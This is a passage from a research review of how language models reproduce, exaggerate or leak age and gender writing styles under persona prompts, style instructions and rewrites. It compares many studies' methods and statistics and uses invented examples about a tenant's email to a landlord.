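*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against style instructions. The researchers had Llama 2 paraphrase short descriptions of everyday situations in male, female and gender-ambiguous styles, using two prompts. A program scored the results with a list of words typical of men's and women's social media posts. The female version scored as more feminine than the male version in 72% of cases with the prompt the researchers call "controlled", but in only 64% with their "style-guided" prompt, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

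The names of the prompts are misleading because both gave instructions about style. The controlled prompt told the model to paraphrase according to the "linguistic style of demographic groups" and to label its answers "Male", "Female" and "Ambiguous", but left it to the model to decide what those styles were. The style-guided prompt added a list of traits for each gender to the same instructions and labels. It described men as "direct", "competitive" and likely to use insults, and women as "tentative", "supportive" and likely to use hedges and apologies.

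Both prompts therefore specify a group's style, like the "write as a 19-year-old would" prompt in the heater example. Neither assigns the model an identity or names features without a group. Much of the list describes personality rather than text, and a model cannot easily make one paraphrased sentence "less interruptive". The experiment shows that adding a list of stereotypes to a label did not help Llama 2, but not that a persona prompt works better than a request for short sentences and few hedges. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) nevertheless cites the experiment as a reason to avoid strict writing guidelines.

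The eight-point gap is also uncertain. Arora and colleagues measured it on a tenth of their data, or about 195 situations. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of two. Changing the settings that control randomness and repetition affected the score more than changing the prompt did, moving it between 53% and 72%. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest score, but they don't report a similar search for the style-guided prompt.

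A higher score may also reflect stronger stereotypes. The controlled prompt produced more than twice the total difference between male and female texts that the style-guided prompt did. Its most distinctive words for men included "buddies" and "buddy", which appeared 185 times in 1,954 paraphrases, and those for women included "adorable" and "gently". When Arora and colleagues used the same kind of prompt for age, "totally" appeared 753 times in the texts whose author was meant to sound under 20. A word list built from real posts counts such words as young or male but does not penalise overuse. The researchers compared the two prompts only for gender.

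### Asking a model to preserve a voice

Sometimes a text already has the right style, and the model only has to preserve it. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested whether models can do this by giving 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One prompt asked the models to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another just to rewrite it, and a third to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". The study measured 13 features of style in the originals and the rewrites.

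When asked only to improve the text, all three models changed all 13 features in the same directions. Contractions fell by 31%, function words by 8% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words became longer and commas more frequent. For example, GPT-5.4 changed one writer's "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9". The average change was 1.11 standard deviations, and it was similar, at 1.16, when the prompt asked for a rewrite without mentioning improvement.

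Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third, to 0.76 standard deviations. Most features still moved in the same direction as before, but the change in contractions and sentence length reversed slightly in two of the models. The instruction cut the increase in word length and emotional words by about 55%, but reduced the loss of function words and first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

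This matters for age and gender because pronouns and other function words were among the features that distinguished groups of bloggers. After the plain request for improvement, the stories' meaning stayed largely the same, but they became harder to tell apart by style. A program could match GPT-5.4's versions to the right originals only 14% of the time, and Claude's and Gemini's less than 2% of the time.

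The request to preserve a voice is a vague style instruction because it doesn't specify which features make up the voice. The models might have kept more of the pronouns if the prompt had told them to keep every "I" and "my". Van Nuenen did not test such a prompt, so the result shows only that models change function words despite a general request to preserve the voice.

### Taking the features from real writing

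Instead of setting the targets by hand, researchers can collect real writing from the group, find its typical features and ask the model to reproduce them. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Helping the Helper* for older adults who need help with technology. They collected 57 questions from 27 people aged 60 to 87 and found four common problems: too many words, too much irrelevant detail, too little detail, and missing information. They used real questions as examples in prompts for GPT-4o, which produced 514 synthetic questions.

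The synthetic questions resembled the real ones on the measures the researchers checked. The ratio of different words to total words was 0.86 in the synthetic questions and 0.84 in the real ones. The two sets also overlapped heavily on a map of the questions' meanings. Two experts on ageing and technology reviewed 50 synthetic questions and thought 40 of them were likely to come from an older adult.

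In the prompt printed in their paper, Sharifi and colleagues ask for the "conversational style typical of older adults" and for the tone older adults "typically use, including hesitations". This comes close to telling the model to emulate a generic "older adult", although they write that they did not do so and wanted to avoid ageist stereotypes. The model received both real examples and an age label, so the study can't separate their effects.

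The label may have brought some stereotypes back. Of the four synthetic questions the paper prints, two mention a grandchild and a third mentions a church meeting. One begins with a granddaughter's gift of a "tablet thingie" and later includes a complaint about "the darn thing". None of the real questions in the paper mentions grandchildren or church. The printed examples are too few to show how common such stereotypes are in the whole collection. The experts' ratings might not reveal them either, because a stereotyped question can also seem likely to come from an older person.

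The study also did not collect questions from younger adults, who may leave out the name of their phone or tell a long story about a frozen screen too. The four problems in how these older adults asked for help may therefore not be signs of age, so even a faithful copy of them might not help a reader guess how old the author is.

### Giving the model samples of writing

A prompt can also include samples of somebody's writing and ask the model to imitate them, without naming any features. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. Each model received five samples by one writer and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the writer's style. For comparison, some models also wrote from the summary alone.

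The researchers trained programs to recognise authors by their writing. The table covers imitations written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. It shows how often the imitated author was among a program's top five predictions, and how often a different program classified the imitation and the original as written by the same person.

| Genre | Author in top five, no samples | Author in top five, five samples | Judged same author, no samples | Judged same author, five samples |
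|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Email | 29% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 10% | 21% |

The samples helped in every genre, but the high scores for news are weak evidence that the model imitated style. The programs recognised most of the journalists even when the model had seen none of their writing, probably because each journalist covers particular topics. The limits of imitation are clearer in blogs, where the real blogger was among the five best guesses for 44% of the imitations, compared with 96% of the blogger's own posts.

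Giving the models up to ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text lowered the recognition scores, perhaps because they showed less of the author's range. Starting the text with the author's own opening words made an AI detector more likely to classify the continuation as human, but did not consistently make the author easier to recognise. In Olar's experiment, adding examples from the target collection also did not reliably bring the features closer to their targets.

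Wang and colleagues did not compare writing samples with a written list of the same author's features, so it is unclear which conveys a style better. Samples from one teenager would also reflect that teenager's habits rather than those of teenagers in general. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the programs recognised the individual author, but the blog posts came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, which records bloggers' age and gender, so researchers could test whether the imitations convey those too.

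## Explanations for the gap between persona prompts and style instructions

Style instructions did better than persona descriptions for most models in the study of simulated customers, but not in every experiment. There are five plausible explanations for this advantage, and several could be true at once. Two of them imply that when a persona prompt seems to fail, the model's output may not be wrong.

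### From identity to features to text

A model prompted with "You are 19 years old" can show that age in its style only if it works out which features go with being 19 and then produces them. An instruction to use short sentences and a casual greeting requires only the second step. If a model can go wrong at either step, the persona prompt should affect the text less than the style instruction does.

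The email about the broken heater shows how much a vague first step can cost. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the email opens with either a casual greeting ("Hey Mark") or a formal one ("Dear Mr Cole"), and that a model asked for one of them produces it 90% of the time. If the prompt gives only an age, the model decides on a casual greeting for 60% of emails from a 19-year-old and 30% of emails from a 60-year-old, then carries out its decision with the same 90% reliability. The share of casual greetings for the 19-year-old is

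0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

and for the 60-year-old it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The rate of casual greetings differs by 24 percentage points between the two ages, compared with 80 points between casual and formal instructions. The 24-point gap is the product of the gap in the model's decisions (0.3) and the gap in its execution (0.8), so it can't be larger than either. A reader who guesses "19" after every casual greeting will be right 62% of the time. The mutual information between the greeting and the persona's age is 0.04 bits, compared with 0.53 bits between the greeting and the one an instruction asked for. A real email has other features too, and several weak clues can add up to a stronger one.

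*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to a causal test of this explanation, although it studies actions rather than prose. Models played three investigation games with the same rules but different stories: a disease outbreak, an IT fault and a diamond theft. At each turn, the model could read, talk to a character, run a test or move. The researchers measured whether a persona stood out in the same way in every game, using a score that is 1 for a perfectly consistent pattern and around 0 for no consistent pattern.

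They then rewrote one persona, who liked learning through "conversation and discussion", so that it valued "dialogic sense-making" instead. In GPT-4o, the persona's consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01. This drop is weak evidence because the original score was not clearly above chance. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of scores exceeded 0.33. A second persona gives better evidence, since its score fell from 0.86 to 0.37 when they replaced its concrete wording. Even so, the number of action words in a description did not significantly predict how well a persona carried over between games. One persona, who skimmed and trusted first impressions, ranked second for consistency even though its description had no action words.

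Some labels work well without naming any features of the text. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) generated 1,080 English conversations with GPT-5.2, varying the personality trait, role (such as salesperson) and style (emotional, rational or unspecified) in the prompt. They had another model rate the speaker's apparent personality. When they compared the effects of trait and role, the trait label accounted for about 93% of the variation in neuroticism ratings. The style instruction substantially affected how agreeable and conscientious the speaker seemed, and it influenced perceived personality even when the prompt named no trait.

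These results fit the two-step explanation if some labels make the first step easy. "Neurotic" suggests worried language in almost any conversation, but "19 years old" suggests much less about how someone would write to a landlord.

A model may also have learned which style goes with an identity but fail to apply it. Van Koevering and Field found that models encode gender-associated wording and explicit markers of gender, such as names, in nearly the same internal locations, which suggests that the models connect gender with style, at least when reading. Adding "write as a 19-year-old would" should close most of the gap if this is the only problem, but not if the model hasn't learned how 19-year-olds write.

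### When a small change is the right one

A persona prompt that barely changes the text may be working correctly. If 19-year-olds and 60-year-olds write almost the same email to a landlord, a faithful model should produce almost the same email for both. This is plausible for many everyday texts, since the gaps between men and women in Congress were small, and age and gender explained only a tiny share of variation once register was taken into account.

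To continue the invented example, suppose that 35% of real 19-year-old tenants and 25% of real 60-year-old tenants use a casual greeting. Another model uses these rates to select a greeting, but still produces the selected greeting only 90% of the time.

| Source of the emails (invented figures) | Casual greeting at 19 | Casual greeting at 60 | Reader guesses the age correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
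| Real tenants | 35% | 25% | 55% |
| Persona prompt, model knows the real rates | 38% | 30% | 54% |
| Persona prompt, model has a vague idea of age | 58% | 34% | 62% |
| Instruction to be casual for 19 and formal for 60 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Ranking the three prompts by the reader's accuracy reverses their order for fidelity. The explicit instruction makes the age easiest to recover, but its emails are the least like those of real tenants. The model with a vague idea of age conveys much less than the instruction does, but it still more than doubles the real gap.

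This explanation also means that small experiments will often miss a gender gap that a persona reproduces accurately. For example, the expected gap of 0.4 articles between men's and women's 80-word emails is only 0.16 standard deviations, because the count varies so much between emails. A researcher would need about 600 emails for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. With 50 emails per persona, a test of articles would usually find no significant difference even if the model had reproduced the human gap perfectly.

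But fidelity requires more than a small difference between personas. A model must also move away from its default style when that style is far from human writing, as the college essays showed it can be. If weak human differences were the whole explanation, adding any realistic adult persona should change the style a lot, and switching between personas should change it only a little. The studies of adult personas described earlier do not clearly show this pattern. For example, Llama 3's baby-boomer persona stayed close to the model's default style and did not closely match the comments on the baby-boomer forum.

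### The pull of the default assistant voice

The models most people use have had extra training to be helpful, which gives them a default writing style. If a persona prompt doesn't say how the person writes, the model may fall back on that style. The default should also affect text written under style instructions, so this explanation has to assume that naming a feature specifies exactly where to depart from the default, while a persona does not.

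The best evidence that training changes style comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to answer questions and follow requests. Before this, a base model has only learned to continue text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, later published in *PNAS*), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The texts ranged from podcast transcripts to academic articles. The researchers used 66 linguistic features to compare each continuation with what the human author had written next.

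Llama 3's base models used these features at rates similar to the human texts. The instruction-tuned models wrote denser prose with more nouns, even when the original was informal. GPT-4o used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often. Larger models were generally no closer to human style than smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues could not compare GPT-4o with its base model, but the difference between the base and instruction-tuned Llama models suggests that instruction tuning is a cause.

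*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) found a similar pattern in 16 models. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human continuations in English. Most models made the texts more informational and less conversational, and spelled out references that human authors left to the context. However, most base models could not produce usable text in Czech.

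One of their tests changed the prompt instead of the model. GPT-3.5 continued the texts after receiving either a short instruction or the long prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, which begins with the statement that the model is ChatGPT. With the long prompt, it wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with the short prompt. Telling a model that it is an assistant may therefore strengthen the assistant voice, although the long prompt also contained other instructions.

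In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default assistant inside three models by studying their activations, the internal numbers a model calculates as it processes text.

1. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, teenager and ghost. Five prompts per role gave 1,200 answers for each.
2. They averaged the activations for each role, using only answers in which the model had taken on the role.
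3. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the ordinary answers.

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, called the assistant axis. A model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default assistant state. The axis closely matches the main way the roles differ. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards are far from it.

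The researchers could also move a model along the axis by changing its activations. When they told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they moved it away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. A model's default assistant character can therefore stop it from fully adopting a persona. Moving the model further often produced mystical or theatrical language, so moving away from the assistant end does not by itself make a model sound like an ordinary person.

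The models stayed near the assistant end when given practical questions and clearly limited tasks, and moved away from it when asked for a particular author's voice. An email asking for a heater repair is a limited task, so the models may stay near the assistant end when writing one, even if the prompt contains a persona.

Lu and colleagues write that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant role. The axis also exists in base models, where it favours helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. It does not measure writing style, so a model could claim to be 19 and still write like an assistant. The dimensions that distinguish roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

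The models also represented youth in a way that had little to do with the assistant. In Qwen and Llama, "teenager" was one of the most extreme roles on the second dimension of variation, alongside "amateur" and "procrastinator". The models evidently associate some traits with teenagers, but these may be stereotypes.

The assistant voice may also differ between models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated human reviewers, but their reviews still formed separate clusters on a map of style. Such maps can exaggerate the separation between groups, but the result suggests that each model keeps some of its own style.

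Training a model to play characters doesn't necessarily restore human variety. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's personas gave questionnaire answers close to those of 47% of real people, compared with only 16% for a version with extra role-play training. They call alignment training a "plausible, though unproven" contributor to persona collapse, unproven because every model they tested had already had such training.

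If the default voice is the main obstacle, rules against the assistant's habits should help a persona prompt even without style targets. *Back in Style* tested such rules only with its rate-based prompt. Adding them to the descriptive prompt would have tested this prediction directly.

### Restraint about stereotypes

Companies also train models to avoid demeaning content. A model might therefore be able to write the way people expect a 19-year-old to write, but avoid doing so because it classifies that style as a stereotype. A request for short sentences would not trigger the same avoidance. This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence.

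In the clearest example, from Xiao and colleagues, the role-play model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups. This was one model openly refusing a disability persona, so it does not show that models tone down the style of young or female personas without saying so. HER-32B also rejected a neurotic, disagreeable accountant as contradictory, which suggests that it had its own stereotype of accountants. In Lee's test, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes declined to match answers to authors, but out of caution about guessing someone's identity, not about writing as someone.

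Several findings count against the idea that models generally avoid stereotyping. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to the average values of the groups described, but by making individuals within each group more alike. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were less varied and contained more marked words. If models avoided stereotypes about sensitive groups, these personas should have been among the least stereotyped.

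Newer training has not always reduced the problem. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) examined replies in which models imitated the user's variety of English. GPT-4 received worse ratings for stereotyping than GPT-3.5 for both standard and minoritised varieties. These studies mainly concern values and content, so a model's sentence style could still be restrained.

If models hold back to avoid causing offence, this should probably affect gender more than age, since writing differently as a woman seems more likely to offend than writing differently as a 19-year-old. In the self-introductions, however, gender was the strongest influence on style much more often than age was. A better test would compare one model before and after safety training, using the same personas. Giving the model permission to imitate a group would not show whether restraint explains the gap, because the permission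 would also act as an instruction to write in that group's style.

### Unequal tests

Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure success. If they count hedges, a prompt that asks for few hedges specifies the feature being measured. A model told only to write as a 19-year-old might instead change its slang, punctuation or choice of details, which a hedge count would miss.

Researchers also often hold persona-prompted text to a harder standard, because they compare it with real people's writing, while text written to a style instruction only has to follow the instruction.

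The AUC score in *Back in Style* does not depend on the named features, so unequal scoring can't explain why it improved. The overall advantage remained when *Back in Style* cut every sample to the same length, even to 150 characters, so it did not come from some customers writing more than others. The score shows that customers differ from one another, but it does not show whether a reader could tell which one is anxious.

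Style instructions have a less consistent advantage when researchers judge both kinds of prompt by the same outcome. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, a gender label alone did better than one combined with a list of traits. Nagao and colleagues had the same model rate the effects of trait labels and style instructions, and which had the stronger effect depended on the trait. Neither study compared a prompt that gave only an age or gender with one that set countable style targets. If the gap exists mostly because the two kinds of prompt were tested differently, it should shrink when readers guess the author's age from both kinds of text and researchers compare both with real writing.

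### Why function words resist instructions

Function words help identify an author's age or gender because they appear in almost every sentence, so small differences in their use add up. Their frequency also makes them hard to control with a prompt.

The number of articles in a text is usually a by-product of the writer's other choices, such as whether to describe an event or name a problem. A tenant could write "I can't sleep because it's freezing in here", which has two pronouns and no articles, or "The lack of heating is making sleep difficult", which has one article and no pronouns. To turn the second version into the first, a model would have to rebuild the sentence around a person and a verb, not just delete "the".

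The assistant voice tends to push in the opposite direction, towards more nouns and fewer references to people. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models reduced pronouns by 31% to 56% even when making minimal edits, while people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. In van Nuenen's experiment, a request to preserve the author's voice did little to protect function words, possibly because such requests are better at stopping models from adding material than at protecting what models tend to remove.

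The differences between how groups of people write are also too small to request in a single text. They are rates across many texts by many people, but a style instruction usually applies to one text at a time. For example, one email can't contain 0.4 more articles ("a", "an" or "the") than another. Asking for a casual greeting in every email from a 19-year-old turns a weak tendency into a rule.

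Varying the instruction between texts can avoid this problem. In the invented example, 35% of real 19-year-olds use a casual greeting and the model follows instructions 90% of the time. Asking for a casual greeting in about 31% of the emails and a formal one in the rest would produce the right rate, since 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1 is about 0.35. For the 60-year-olds, a casual greeting should be requested in about 19% of the emails. Someone would first have to measure how real tenants write, separately for each kind of text.

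A model that used each feature as often as a group does would still not fully reproduce the group's writing, because features occur together. People who write "Hey" may also write shorter sentences and leave out the sign-off, so choosing each feature independently would create combinations that few people use. Changing only individual words is even more limited. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* describes a 2016 study of tweets in which Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found that simple word substitution failed to capture the differences between demographic groups' styles.

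The situation can also weaken the effect of an explicit target. In one of their game experiments, Wang, Lester and Srivastava told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing. The requested action became more common in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game, but its share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games with different stories. If writing works the same way, "use a casual tone" will produce a more formal email to a landlord than to a friend.

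## Demographic signals that appear without being requested

People often ask a model for a text without mentioning an author, but demographic information can still enter the text or survive in it. We can call this attribute leakage. Suppose the tenant with the broken heater asks a model for help and gives no age or gender. The email may sound like an older man wrote it because the model tends to write that way. If the tenant supplied a draft, some of their writing habits may survive the model's edits. The wording of the request, or a hobby the tenant mentioned earlier in the chat, may also change what the model writes.

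Researchers have studied these three forms of leakage with different texts and measures. A model can show one without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### The author that a rewrite implies

As described earlier, classifiers attributed most model-written college essays to applicants with college-educated parents, although no prompt had specified such an author. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar default in rewritten texts. They gave GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 the congressional speeches in which men used more articles and women more social words, and asked the models either to rephrase each speech or to use the best syntax and grammar.

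The researchers trained classifiers on the original speeches, applied them to the rewrites, and examined the predictions that changed from right to wrong. These new errors moved speakers into older age groups much more often than into younger ones (*d* = 1.09), whereas they should have gone about equally in both directions if rewriting only blurred the signal. In rewrites by Gemini and GPT-3.5, the classifiers also misclassified more women as men than men as women (*d* = 0.37). Llama 2's rewrites caused about as many errors in each direction.

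Each observation behind these values is one training run of a classifier, and *d* compares the share of guesses that moved up in age with the share that moved down. Even a small imbalance would produce a large *d* if it recurred in nearly every run, so a *d* of 1.09 does not mean that a rewrite makes someone sound 1.09 standard deviations older.

The later study by Sourati and colleagues, now published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports the same shifts as the earlier paper, with identical statistics, so the two papers count as one result. The later study describes the shifts as consistent across models, but the earlier paper found the male shift in only two of its three models.

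The age shift could also be partly an artefact of the speeches, which run from 1873 to 2017. If the recent speakers in the sample are older on average than the early ones, the classifiers may have learned to associate modern wording with older speakers, which would make the modern English of all three models seem older. This would not explain the gender shift, because no woman sat in Congress before 1917, so modern wording should make a speaker sound more female. Both papers rely on classifiers for these results, so we don't know whether a human reader would notice either shift.

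### What a rewrite leaves of the real author

Rewriting can make everyone sound older or more male and still preserve differences between people. To measure how much of these differences remained, Sourati and colleagues compared the classifiers' F1 scores before and after rewriting. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing remained.

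| Attribute | Original speeches | Rewritten speeches | Random guessing | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |

The scores for gender and age fell by similar amounts after rewriting, but the classifiers were already poor at recognising age. They ended up barely better than random guessing on age, while on gender they kept almost two-thirds of their advantage over guessing.

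Some gender differences in word use survived rewriting better than this. Women used more social words than men by 0.36 standard deviations in the originals and 0.28 in the rewrites, and the second figure is well within the uncertainty range of the first (0.21 to 0.51). In *Secret Keepers*, the association between gender and the use of articles (“a,” “an” and “the”) persisted with every model and both prompts. The gap in negative emotion words, however, shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap in anxiety words disappeared after rewriting in the earlier of the two papers but survived in the later one.

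A classifier can become less accurate on rewritten text even when the gap between men and women survives, because it learned its cutoff from unedited text. Suppose rewriting lowered everyone's rate of social words by two percentage points. The men's average would fall from 7.51% to 5.51% and the women's from 8.26% to 6.26%, leaving the gap unchanged. But a classifier that kept the old midpoint of 7.89% as its cutoff would label about 83% of the speakers as men. Its accuracy would fall from 57% to 55%, and every new error would be a woman labeled as a man. Moving the cutoff to the new midpoint of 5.89% would restore the original accuracy.

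The same example shows how rewritten speeches could seem more male without losing any information about gender. In practice, some markers probably shift for everyone, while others, such as negative emotion words, lose much of their connection with gender.

A standardised gap (*d*) can also persist when the absolute gap shrinks, if writing within each group becomes more alike. When Llama 3 rephrased stories from Reddit, the variance of their writing complexity fell by half, so the standard deviation fell by about 30%. If the difference between two groups also shrank by 30%, *d* would stay the same.

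### Rewriting as a disguise

Some people may use a model to hide who wrote a text. The published scores probably overstate how well this protects them, because the classifiers were trained only on unedited speeches. Someone who expected a rewrite could run the training texts through the same model and train a new classifier on the results. That classifier could learn from the differences in social words and articles that remain after rewriting.

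In *Secret Keepers*, asking the model to rephrase a text hid the author's traits, especially gender, age and party, better than asking it to correct the grammar. The amount of text may also matter. In a test on empathy, which used essays by 57 people reacting to news articles, rewriting reduced the classifiers' performance less when each person's essays were combined than when the classifiers treated every essay separately. A person who publishes many rewritten posts may therefore reveal more than someone who sends one email.

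Rewriting also preserves most of the content. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, 87% of the rewrites in the later study scored above 0.95. In the earlier study, rephrasing removed the grammatical slips from one student's essay but kept the mention of a weekend spent "partying instead of studying". A reader can guess the author's age from that detail without looking at function words.

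Rewriting a text can also hide which person wrote it without hiding that person's demographic group. Van Nuenen's rewritten stories were hard to match to their originals, but they may still have revealed the author's gender. A landlord who receives a rewritten complaint might be unable to tell which of 20 tenants sent it but still guess correctly that it came from a woman.

### When the wording of a request changes the answer

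A request can influence the style of the generated text even when the user supplies no draft. Van Koevering and Field tested this with the 427 requests described earlier, each of which has a women-associated and a men-associated version. They gave both versions to GPT-4 and to smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and compared the resulting emails, job applications and resignation letters.

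The women-associated requests generally led to simpler and less formal documents, most clearly for emails and job applications. On a measure of formality that compares noun-like with verb-like words, GPT-4's emails averaged 60.2 after the women-associated requests and 63.1 after the others, and its job applications averaged 66.0 and 67.7, respectively. Judging by the published p-value, the gap for job applications is about 0.3 standard deviations, so someone guessing the kind of request from one application's formality would be right about 56% of the time. Only GPT-4's emails were also shorter, although the abstract describes the responses in general as shorter.

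Some of the difference may come from the model copying the user. Emails written in response to women-associated requests averaged 1.5 hedges, compared with 1.0 for the others. But the two kinds of request differed by about 15 points in formality, while the resulting emails differed by only 3, and the much greater politeness of the women-associated requests did not carry over to the emails at all.

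Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use wording as a proxy for the user's gender, but their experiment can't separate this from a response to the wording alone. A human assistant who receives a chatty request might write a chattier draft without considering the sender's gender. The overlap between wording and names inside the model, mentioned earlier, doesn't settle the question either, because Van Koevering and Field describe the two signals as largely independent.

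The requests also differed in ways other than subtle gender cues. Human raters gave the women-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the men-associated versions 4.33, so the experiment partly compares odd requests with normal ones. Some rewrites may also have revealed a gender outright, because the instructions told GPT-4 to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her". One request for a sailing instructor's cover letter gained the phrase "her passion for the water and sailing", although the original did not give the instructor's gender.

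It is also unclear whether the difference would matter to an employer. In a small additional test, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters and judged which author seemed more competent. It rated 67 pairs as ties, chose the document from the men-associated request in 25, and chose the other document in 11.

### What models infer about the person asking

A model can tailor an answer to a user's unstated gender only if it infers that gender from the conversation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether the topics a user discusses are enough to reveal it. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, which kept the user's writing style nearly constant while the foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits varied. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread, and others used items stereotypically associated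 with a group, such as beer with men.

The researchers tested three small open models by asking them about the user and by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When users had not stated their demographics, stereotyped topics hardly affected the answers to direct questions such as "What is my gender?", and the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. The probes, however, often detected a large shift. In Gemma 2, stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of users whom the probe classified as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8%. Topics associated with women, men or teenagers also had significant effects in Gemma and Llama.

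Even after simulated users stated their gender, discussing interests associated with another gender could lead the probe to assign them the wrong one, up to 38.6% of the time in Llama 3.1. The effect on the models' answers was less consistent. When users asked for advice, recommendations or stories, only Gemma reliably mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

A stated age often had no visible effect. After six rounds of neutral conversation, Gemma mentioned the user's age group in about 38% of its answers to questions where age should have mattered. Another 56% mentioned no age group, and almost none named only the wrong one. Gemma could have adapted the answers that mentioned no age group to the user's age, but a keyword search for age groups would not detect that.

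Small changes in writing style can also affect what a probe detects. The forum post *What gives you away* describes a test with 520 pairs of messages, where the messages in each pair differed in only one feature. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding an emoji moved the gender estimate more than any other edit and changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Switching to British spelling or expanding contractions had almost no effect on any attribute. The pattern was similar in three other models.

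The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages. The probe gave a neutral message a 94% chance of coming from a man. "As a mum of three" lowered this only to about 50%, and "My husband and I" raised it to 97%. The probe apparently responds to gendered words as well as to clues about the user's own gender. In the conversations by Neplenbroek and colleagues, probes for Llama and Gemma also tended to classify users as children when no age was given, so a probe's output should not be treated as the model's firm inference about the user.

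There is little evidence that these internal shifts change the answer. The forum post gives one example, a user asking how to stay calm during turbulence. After an emoji was added, the advice dealt more openly with anxiety. This change disappeared when the internal gender estimate was moved back towards male.

*DAIQ* asked 18 models to guess the demographics of people who had written 212 neutral questions, such as how to apply for a business loan. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53, while GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. Telling the other models to abstain when there was not enough evidence removed nearly all their gender guesses. A model's guess on request therefore doesn't show that it would make the same assumption when just answering the question.

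*DAIQ* also checked whether the models' guesses about a user's gender matched their ordinary answers. It compared each ordinary answer with the answers the model gave when told that the user was a man and when told that the user was a woman. For three models, the ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed male, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female version. Across models and genders, the effect ranged from 0.04 to 0.49 standard deviations. The study did not test age.

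### When the prompt states who the user is

Chat systems with memory can store facts about users and include them in later prompts. Even when the prompt states these facts, a demographic signal in the answer counts as leakage if nobody asked for it. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* with 1,055 programming problems, for which the user's identity should be irrelevant. Their prompts said that the model was assisting a developer of a certain nationality, gender and level of experience.

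Gemini 2.5 Pro often used the user's nationality or gender without being asked to. Its reasoning or answer contained a greeting linked to the user's nationality, such as "Olá", in 65.6% of cases and a reference to gender in 19.2%. In a third of cases, it used at least four words in a language associated with the user's nationality, although the prompts were in English. Greetings appeared mostly in the final answer, while references to nationality and gender were more common in the reasoning. For example, 30.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned nationality, compared with 8.6% of the answers.

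These figures are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the user's background and chose the one where it leaked most clearly into the output. Their results show that a stated identity can have an obvious effect, but not how often it does in ordinary products.

The effect on the code itself is less certain. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems without a user description and 66.0% on average with one, but only one of the 18 descriptions made a statistically significant difference. GPT-OSS-120B appeared to be 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more accurate with a description. However, it failed to complete many answers, most often when it had no description, which may have distorted the comparison.

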